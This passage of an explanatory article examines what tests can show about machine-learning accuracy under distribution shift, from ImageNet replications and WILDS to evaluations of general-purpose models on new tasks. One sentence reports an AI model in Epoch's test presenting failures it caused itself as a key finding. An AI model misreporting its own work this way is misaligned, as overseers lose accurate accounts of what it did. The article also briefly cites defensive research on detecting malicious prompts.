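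A more encouraging theorem by Aaronson and colleagues allows some inputs to be entirely new. It guarantees transfer if the training and target data match on the features that determine the right answer and on any others the learned model uses, however much they differ otherwise. The guarantee could therefore cover an app that judged leaves only by their spots, even when the background changed. But the developer would have to know that the app ignores the background, and a good score on white boards does not show that.

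### Equal scores and different models

The problem of choosing between rules that fit the data equally well also arises in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score barely helped predict its score on the altered pictures. The standard deviation was much smaller for some changes, such as 0.3 points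 for brightened pictures.

They found the same pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but chance would not easily explain the difference in spread.

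Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early case numbers show only how fast infections are growing, which is the rate at which each infected person infects others minus the recovery rate. An infection rate of 1.3 per day with an illness lasting one day gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does an infection rate of 0.4 per day with an illness lasting ten days. Both fit the early data perfectly. But in the standard epidemic model, about 3 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 40 percent in the second.

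Underspecification differs from the shortcuts described earlier. D'Amour and colleagues cite a shortcut in a skin cancer model, which relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so any model with the best possible in-domain score would have used them. With underspecification, some copies may work well in the new domain and others badly, and the developer cannot tell which from the held-out test. A successful test in a new domain therefore applies only to the copy that was tested. If the company retrains the model, even with the same code and data, it should repeat the test.

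Disagreement between copies does give a warning without any labels. On pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of the 50 copies disagreed 51 percent of the time. When two copies disagree, at least one is wrong, so the average error had to be at least 25 percent. The actual error was 74 percent, because copies that agree can both be wrong.

### Causal reasons for a transfer

Sometimes a developer has a scientific reason to expect that a result will carry over. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out when such reasons are enough. The paper studies treatment effects rather than model accuracy, but the problem is similar. In its main example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can average the age-specific effects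 using New York's age distribution. Suppose the treatment helps 2 in 100 people under 50 and 10 in 100 people 50 and over. If 30 percent of people in Los Angeles and 60 percent in New York are 50 or over, the overall effect is 4.4 in 100 in Los Angeles and 6.8 in 100 in New York.

This is the same arithmetic as importance weighting, but whether it is right depends on what causes the difference between the cities. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and found that skills differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies without adjustment if New Yorkers learn the language younger and the cities' age distributions are the same, but not if the skills differ because New Yorkers are older. Since nobody recorded age, the data fit both explanations.

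Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw a *selection diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and a square marks each mechanism that may differ between the populations. A mechanism without a square is assumed to be the same in both. A set of algebraic rules then determines whether a study's result transfers from one population to the other, and by what formula. If every mechanism has a square, the study provides no help. The method makes the assumption behind each missing square visible, but justifying it requires outside knowledge. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and many product claims also fit that description.

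For the leaf app, a plant scientist could support the assumption that a disease causes the same spots in greenhouses and gardens. This would show that a model could work in both places, so λ may be small, but this app may still not have learned to use the spots.

### Tighter bounds and the option to refuse

Recent work has improved the guarantees, but they still include the hidden term, λ. Stavropoulos starts from a standard bound that adds together λ, a measure of divergence and the best achievable training error. He removes the training error from the sum by training the model towards a different goal. In the leaf example, if the best achievable greenhouse error were 3 percent and the other terms stayed the same, the bound would fall from 17 to 14 percent.

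Another approach, which *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends, lets the algorithm reject a new domain. The algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new domain. It then either rejects the domain because the shift is too large or returns a model with a proof that its error there is nearly optimal. The benchmark for "optimal" includes λ, so an accepted model may still do badly if no single rule works in both domains. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) compares this approach with methods that refuse individual inputs. Refusing individual inputs seems more practical for a product, because an app that declines to judge flash pictures, for example, has a narrower advertised domain and its developer has less to prove.

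### What a test in the new domain buys

Testing the model on a random sample of labelled cases from the new domain avoids most of these assumptions. The test measures the target error directly, so the developer does not need to know the divergence, λ or the causes of the shift.

If none of *n* cases fails, the rule from the Pieces example puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, when *n* is above 30. The rule comes from the probability of seeing no failures by chance. For example, if the true failure rate were 1 percent, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

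| Independent cases without a failure | Upper limit from 3/*n* | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Reducing the limit tenfold requires ten times as many cases. A single failure in 300 cases would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The cases must be independent. Suppose the 300 pictures come from ten gardens, and the app tends to work on all the pictures from a garden or on none of them. The company then has closer to ten independent cases, and the upper limit on the share of gardens where the app fails is about 26 percent. To make a claim about gardens in general, the company should sample pictures from many gardens.

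*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies the same issue in training. It gives nearly matching upper and lower limits on how many domains a learner must see to do well on new ones from the same population. These limits could justify a claim about hospitals or gardens that nobody tested individually, provided that those in the training data resemble a random draw, but developers more often use whichever hospitals agree to share data. *Rural Readiness* (2026) considers domains that an adversary chooses instead of a random draw, which is closer to the situation of a seller that cannot control who buys its product. It proves lower limits on the data required and examines how labelled samples from the target domain change them.

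Labelled target cases also help in training. Ben-David and colleagues consider a model that minimises a weighted average of its source and target errors. The gap between that average and the true target error is at most the source weight times the sum of λ and half the divergence. In the leaf example, the maximum gap is 14 points if the source has all the weight and 7 points if it has half. The company should keep the labelled target cases it trains on separate from those it uses for the final test.

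### Claims that the theory supports

A developer with only a held-out test can claim a level of performance on new cases from the training distribution. If the users differ from that distribution only in their mix of groups, and the test covered every group, the developer can reweight the results to match the users' mix, as long as it states the assumption that each group is as hard among users as it was in the test. If the test left out a group, the developer can give a range, such as the 9 to 29 percent above, or exclude that group from the advertised use. A causal argument can justify a statement that the developer *expects* the model to work elsewhere, but an accuracy figure for the new domain requires a test there.

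A claim about "any text" or "any plant" is therefore hard to support from theory alone, but even a small test can be useful. Workado could have run its detector on 300 pieces of AI-written marketing copy. At 53 percent sensitivity, the figure the FTC quoted for non-academic text, the detector would have missed about 140 of them.

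## Controlled experiments: accuracy when the test data change

Theory can bound the drop in accuracy on new data, but measuring the actual drop requires a test. Researchers have therefore retested thousands of trained models on data that differ from the original test data in a known way. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, because photographs are easy to collect and label again.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

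ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, such as payphones and rocking chairs. Developers had compared their models on the same test pictures for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set using the original method for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

The researchers searched Flickr, the photo site that supplied much of the original ImageNet collection, for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the old ones. Like ImageNet's creators, they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained original test pictures, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies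 for both sets. They then drew ten new pictures per category, with about the same spread of frequencies as the original test pictures, and removed any with wrong labels.

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. With 10,000 pictures, chance shifts a model's score by only about one point either way.

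New accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting to the test, which had seemed the likely explanation because developers had spent years tuning models against the same pictures. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained little on new pictures. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

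They think it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of pictures matters, they built two more test sets from the same candidates, changing only the selection rule.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
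| Take the ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. The matched set was surprisingly hard, given that its average selection frequency was slightly higher than the original test's 0.71. Noisy votes may explain part of this. An unclear picture can get a high frequency from ten workers by luck, and a Flickr search returns many unclear pictures, so the matched set may have been harder than its frequencies suggest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which human accuracy, by contrast, was similar on the old and new sets.

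The ranking of the models hardly changed. In Recht and colleagues' simple explanation, every picture has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If a strong model gets 84 percent right and a weak one 69 percent, their formula might give 73 and 54 percent after every picture becomes harder by the same amount. The order stays the same, and the stronger model loses less, as in the real data. This explanation assumes that the same pictures are hard for every model, which is less plausible when models rely on different shortcuts.

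A developer could therefore have used the old test to support the claim that one model classified Flickr photographs of this kind better than another. The test gave much weaker support for the claim that the best model was 83 percent accurate on such photographs, even though the source, period and labelling instructions had stayed the same.

### Shifts taken from real use

Advertised uses usually involve bigger changes than a repeated Flickr search. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets in which the training and test data come from different sources, such as different hospitals, cameras, countries or users. In one, Camelyon17, a model judges whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains tumour. Average accuracy was 93.2 percent on held-out patches from the training hospitals' slides and 70.3 percent on patches from another hospital.

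Part of such a gap could arise because the second test is harder for any model. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a model finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to pick out. The researchers therefore compared two models on the same test region, one trained without pictures from that region and one trained with some. The first scored 49.6 percent and the second 63.3 percent. Dense planting can't explain that difference, because both models were tested on the same fields. The two Camelyon17 figures lack this control, so they may overstate or understate the effect of the shift.

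For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell a lot. They also examined real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as product reviews from different categories and driving scenes from different places, but left them out. WILDS is therefore good evidence that a realistic change can seriously reduce accuracy, but it can't show how often this happens.

The study also gives developers little reason to expect that a special training method will solve the problem. The researchers tried three methods designed for distribution shift, and on most of the datasets none clearly improved on ordinary training. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) similarly found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the specialised methods on seven other datasets.

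### Accuracy on the line

The regular pattern in the ImageNet experiment proved common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on data like its training data and on changed data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many changes, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after the axes were stretched near 0 and 100 percent. In-domain accuracy explained 98 percent of the variation in accuracy on satellite images from later years, measured in the region where each model did worst. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, fell on the same line as modern networks.

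Training a model longer or on more data from the same source raised its accuracy on both the original and the changed test data, but did not lift it above the line relating the two accuracies across models. Accuracy was usually lower on the changed data, even for better models.

The trend in the ImageNet replication is compatible with the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that a model's ordinary score barely helps predict its score on altered pictures. The replication's models ranged from 21 to 83 percent on the ordinary test, and a trend across that range is of little use for choosing between near-identical copies like the 50 that D'Amour and colleagues tested, which differed by only about a tenth of a point.

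The leaf company could use the line to predict a new app version's accuracy in gardens from its greenhouse score. It would first have to test several earlier versions on labelled garden pictures to find the line's slope and height.

Taori and colleagues use the line to separate robustness from general accuracy. A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the changed data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-domain score:

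effective robustness = accuracy on changed data − predicted accuracy on changed data

For a model that scores 75 percent on the original ImageNet test, the line from the replication predicts a score of 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63 percent, on the new pictures. An ordinary model that scores 63 percent has an effective robustness of zero. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that a more robust type of model with the same original score loses only 6 points. It therefore scores 69 percent on the new pictures and has an effective robustness of about 6 points.

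Positive effective robustness doesn't guarantee a better product. Taori and colleagues tested models given adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the model. On one set of video frames, the models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But for the network design that allowed a direct comparison, the training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. A seller could truthfully advertise the 6.7-point figure for a model that made more mistakes than the version it replaced.

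### The case for broad training data

The strongest evidence for broad claims comes from models with broad training data. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that more varied training data was the only remedy that helped with several natural shifts, but the gains were small. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the best model trained on more varied data scored 2.1 percentage points above the accuracy predicted from its original ImageNet score, and one trained on 300 million pictures scored slightly below its predicted accuracy.

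OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the web with their accompanying text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible categories, so it needs no examples from the test's own training set. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compares CLIP with ordinary ImageNet models on seven natural shifts, including sketches and objects seen from odd angles. CLIP's gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the changed data was up to 75 percent smaller than theirs.

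The web pictures used to train CLIP might have included the test pictures, so its developers searched for duplicates across 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2 percent, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. They couldn't check how many duplicates their detector had missed among 400 million pictures, but memorised test pictures seem unlikely to explain the result.

Fang and colleagues then tested whether CLIP's robustness came from the captions or from the pictures. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with that text as captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The captions gave no additional robustness. The number of pictures could not explain CLIP's robustness either, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the data moves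 a model along the line. They concluded that the variety of the pictures was the main cause. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper also relies on similarly varied training data.

Varied training data can support a broad claim about a model's use, but that depends on what the variety includes. CLIP correctly classified only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy test, and a simple statistical model that used the raw pixels did better. When the developers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no pictures like those digits. They called it "a naive assumption" that a large and varied dataset makes all data effectively in-domain. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was largely limited to natural shifts.

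A broad model can also become narrower when a company adapts it to its own task. CLIP's developers fitted a new classifier to the model's internal features, using ImageNet's training pictures. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the rebuilt ImageNet test, which most resembles the original, but fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and by 3.8 on objects in unusual settings. The results in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) are more encouraging. CLIP models retrained on ImageNet lost some robustness but stayed well ahead of models trained only on ImageNet. Either way, if the leaf company adapts a broad model to greenhouse pictures, it shouldn't quote the original model's results for the adapted one.

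Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, also question whether recent progress comes from the methods for handling new domains. These methods now usually start from models trained on web data, so better scores may reflect the starting model.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

The tissue slides in Camelyon17 are the clearest exception in the experiments by Miller and colleagues. Models that were about 95 percent accurate on the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent on the new hospital, so a buyer who knew only the first figure could have inferred almost nothing about accuracy there. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Heavily altering the training images to add variation reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

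The models that score best in-domain sometimes do worse than others on out-of-domain data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in several real datasets. They point out that many studies would miss it because researchers commonly keep only the models with the best in-domain scores, and so discard the ones that would have done best out-of-domain.

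Wrong labels in the training data can cause models with better in-domain accuracy to do worse when the test data change. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) coloured handwritten digits so that colour was weakly linked to the right answer, and mislabelled some of the training digits. They then tested the models on correctly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and answer. Models that did better in-domain also did better on the changed digits when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The same reversal occurred with satellite images, but not when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted all the wrong labels. A developer who trains longer to improve the in-domain score may therefore make the product worse for its customers.

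There can also be a reversal that an upward line doesn't show. Suppose the leaf company compares two versions of its app, and 30 percent of garden pictures show a leaf held in someone's hand.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse pictures | 90% | 80% |
| Garden pictures without a hand (70%) | 85% | 70% |
| Garden pictures with a hand (30%) | 40% | 55% |
| **All garden pictures** | 71.5% | 65.5% |

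Version A is better in the greenhouse and in gardens overall, which fits the usual line, but it is clearly the worse choice for growers who hold the leaf. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar subsets of examples in widely used benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, searches the changed test data for examples on which the usual line breaks down. The pictures in the subsets it found had something recognisable in common.

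A search for reversals will tend to find some, so these subsets can't show how common the problem is among users. The subsets could also just contain hard pictures. To avoid confusing difficulty with shortcuts, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, according to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from their university. The pictures also resemble each other, which makes it less likely that the reversals are due to chance.

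Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and blame the benchmarks. Suppose a model has learned to recognise cows partly by grass. A new test set of cows on grass in another country will not expose the shortcut, and the model that was more accurate on the original test will probably be more accurate on this one too. Only a test with cows away from grass, or other animals on grass, would expose it. On this view, the straight line partly results from which changes researchers happened to include. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen complains that the field tends to assume ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

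### Holding out whole datasets

Developers who pool data from many sources can run a cross-domain test without collecting more. In ordinary cross-validation, they split the pooled examples at random into, say, five parts, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every source then appears in both training and test data. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, they instead train on all sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source.

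Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two procedures on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, meaning inputs that try to make a language model misbehave. The classifiers took as input a language model's internal activations as it processed each prompt. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 to hold out one at a time.

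For the main language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. This means the classifier ranked 8.8 percent of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4 percent. Across four language models, holding out whole datasets lowered the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points.

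### Predicting a drop without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a test. A company may have thousands of customers' pictures of leaves but no expert to say which leaves are diseased, so a method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled pictures would be useful.

One method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose the leaf app is right on 90 percent of labelled greenhouse pictures. The company finds the confidence level that 90 percent of those pictures exceed, say 0.7. If only 75 percent of garden pictures exceed 0.7, the company predicts 75 percent accuracy in gardens. Another method compares several models and treats frequent disagreement as a sign of frequent error. Both methods can fail when models make the same mistakes with high confidence.

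Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 changed datasets. They used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is a reversed one. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Changed data | Confidence method | Agreement method | Effective methods, out of 10 |
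|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures with artificial noise, blur and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods worked best on artificial damage, which is mostly what earlier studies had tested them on. They were much less reliable on several changes that a seller would worry about. On the tissue slides, a hospital that chose the model with the best agreement score would probably have picked one of the worse models.

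Even a rank correlation of 1 doesn't show how large the errors are. If a method predicted accuracies of 95, 90 and 85 percent for three models whose true accuracies were 65, 60 and 55 percent, the ranking would be perfect, but every prediction would be 30 points too high. Yu and colleagues use rank correlation because only a few of the methods predict an accuracy, so their main results can't provide a margin of error for an advertised accuracy.

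The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained had a 51 percent rate of disagreement on familiar objects in unusual settings. A developer who took that figure as the models' error rate would have underestimated it by 23 percentage points. This is a single, difficult case, but it is reason enough to treat a prediction of accuracy made without labels as a warning and not as evidence for an accuracy claim.

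### From benchmark shifts to an unknown deployment

The average drop across many benchmarks is not a reliable estimate of the drop in use, because researchers do not draw benchmarks at random from the places where people use models. Koh and colleagues looked for large drops. ImageNet-A, another common test, contains only pictures that a particular network had misclassified, which exaggerates the failures of similar networks. Other benchmarks may be too easy, if Salaudeen and his co-authors are right that they leave out the most harmful shifts. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they cancel out.

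Robustness to one kind of change is also weak evidence of robustness to another. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial damage, such as added noise, was at best weakly related to robustness to natural changes. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard set of photographs but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

A benchmark can still refute a general claim. A 23-point drop in accuracy at one new hospital disproves the claim that a model "works equally well at any hospital". Supporting a positive claim requires a closer match between the benchmark and the deployment. In the WILDS wildlife dataset, the researchers randomly divided hundreds of camera locations between training and test data. Test accuracy is therefore a fair estimate of accuracy at an untested camera from the same population, but it would be a much poorer guide to a camera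 on a different continent or one pointed at a bird feeder.

The leaf company could copy this design by choosing some of its gardens at random and keeping all their pictures out of training. If none of the gardens grew roses, the result still wouldn't support advertising the app for roses.

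## Tests of general-purpose models on new tasks

The leaf company knows that it trained its app without roses, but a gardener who shows a rose leaf to a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can't tell whether its training data included thousands of diseased roses or none. Developers mostly don't disclose the large collections of text and images they use to train these models, and the advertised domain is almost everything. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, covers computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI also says that the model can fill in online forms, organize a calendar and analyze scientific data. Outsiders who want to test such claims usually use unpublished or newly made tasks.

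### What "new" means when the training data are secret

A task can lie outside a model's training distribution because it requires a new method or because its setting is new, as with a company's private software. If a question is merely unpublished, the model has not seen that exact question and its answer, but it may have seen many similar ones. For example, if a model has learned from a million exercises on compound interest, a new exercise with different amounts is more like a held-out test than a distribution shift. Without the training data, outsiders can rarely tell how close a new question is to the old ones.

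The limited guarantee is still useful. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classifies 13.8 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, as contaminated by earlier exposure. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. Some of that loss may come from clumsy rewording, but a seller who quotes a score on a public exam can't tell a customer how much of the score comes from memorization.

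### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A specialist could typically solve one within about a day. Many contributors modified a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem, for example, moves a five-dimensional calculation about black holes to four dimensions, so the solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically.

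The researchers tested five *agents*, models with tools for tasks such as running code. Each agent attempted the problems without hints, once with web search and once without. To make grading automatic, they set numerical values for the quantities in each formula and checked only the final numbers.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
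| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which no agent solved. Several of its other answers seemed wrong until the experts found and corrected mistakes in their own solutions. Wrong answer keys are common in this kind of test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an older collection of difficult questions.

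Researchers tend to recheck an answer key when a strong model's answer differs from it, so an error that appears in both is likely to go unnoticed. That could have happened here, because some contributors used AI to solve their own problems. For the same reason, Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that some answers leaked. Neither problem seems large enough to explain 49 correct answers, but the sample is small. One failure in 50 independent cases would put the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at about 9 percent. These cases weren't fully independent, because some problems were linked and the organizers invited experts they knew.

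Removing web search made little difference, although many problems rely on formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of that literature. Much of the physics was therefore familiar to the models, even though the answers were new. Astra could accurately adapt known methods to changed problems in many specialties, a substantial form of generalization that weaker models often lacked. For example, with web search, Gemini and GLM both applied the published five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional problem. *PHYRD* (2026) separately tests deriving published results, with 63 problems, and working under changed theoretical conditions, with 43.

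### Open problems and unfamiliar games

Open problems are a stricter test of novelty because there is no known solution to leak. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among those that AI agents solved in 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

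Physics was slower to produce such results, and in October Chandra and colleagues still saw no notable breakthrough by autonomous agents. Within weeks, Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics.

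These proofs show that models can do more than repeat answers they have seen. They are much less useful for estimating how often a model will succeed, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom report the failures. The Riemann proof came from a mathematician working with a model, so a customer without a mathematician may not get similar results.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of Astra on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that models may know well because it is nearly ten years old. The testers at Epoch AI, a research group, therefore added the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17 percent of runs in the original and 35 percent in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players also win more often, with their win rate rising from an estimated 85 percent to about 95 percent.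 The odds of winning rose 3.4-fold for these players and 2.6-fold for Astra. Unfamiliarity may have lowered Astra's win rate slightly, but its skill clearly carried over. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to act in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI quotes the ARC Prize Foundation as finding that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of levels.

### Epoch's test on its own work

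In October, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, in five areas including graphic design, data center research and research design. Mantell and Stewart say that each model received about the same context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without help. Epoch scored the results against the standards it uses for human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the rubric on average.

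This doesn't mean the models could do 65 percent of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. Under hand grading, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

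The index combines many benchmark results into one number. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it, and gives harder benchmarks more influence. Models that tie on such an index can still differ greatly in particular areas. In an earlier comparison, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind in software engineering.

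Some of the 17-point gap could be luck. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. A gap of 17 would then be suggestive but not conclusive. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order, ranking GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as law, finance and chip design, despite its weakness in software engineering. A buyer should therefore prefer the test that most resembles the intended work, and a seller shouldn't present either ranking as applying to professional work in general.

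### Right once and right every time

A single score doesn't show whether a model would succeed again on the same task. In the physics test, Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once with web search and once without, and they warn that a model's output can differ between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems in each run, but the two sets were not identical. For example, it solved one problem without web search but kept hitting its output limit on that problem with web search. The search results may have caused some of these differences, and chance others.

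Suppose a model answers 97 percent of an exam's questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same 3 percent, it will answer the other 97 percent correctly every time it repeats the exam. If it instead has a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each independent try, it will answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 86 percent of the time. A single run of the exam is not enough to tell which case applies, but the difference matters to a customer who gives the model the same kind of task every day.

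A seller should therefore repeat each task several times, with small changes in wording, before advertising the model as reliable for it. The seller should also report the share of tasks on which every try succeeded, because the average across tries would be about 97 percent in both cases.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

This record may be uneven because models do best where a computer can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They cite a study in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents.

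The training distribution may explain this. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and software rewards the successful ones. This is easy in mathematics and coding, where software can judge an attempt immediately, but hard when the task is to choose a research direction. A new calculation has a new answer, but the model has probably practised that kind of task an enormous number of times.

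Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the November update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Models kept improving at an exponential rate on some capabilities, but when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

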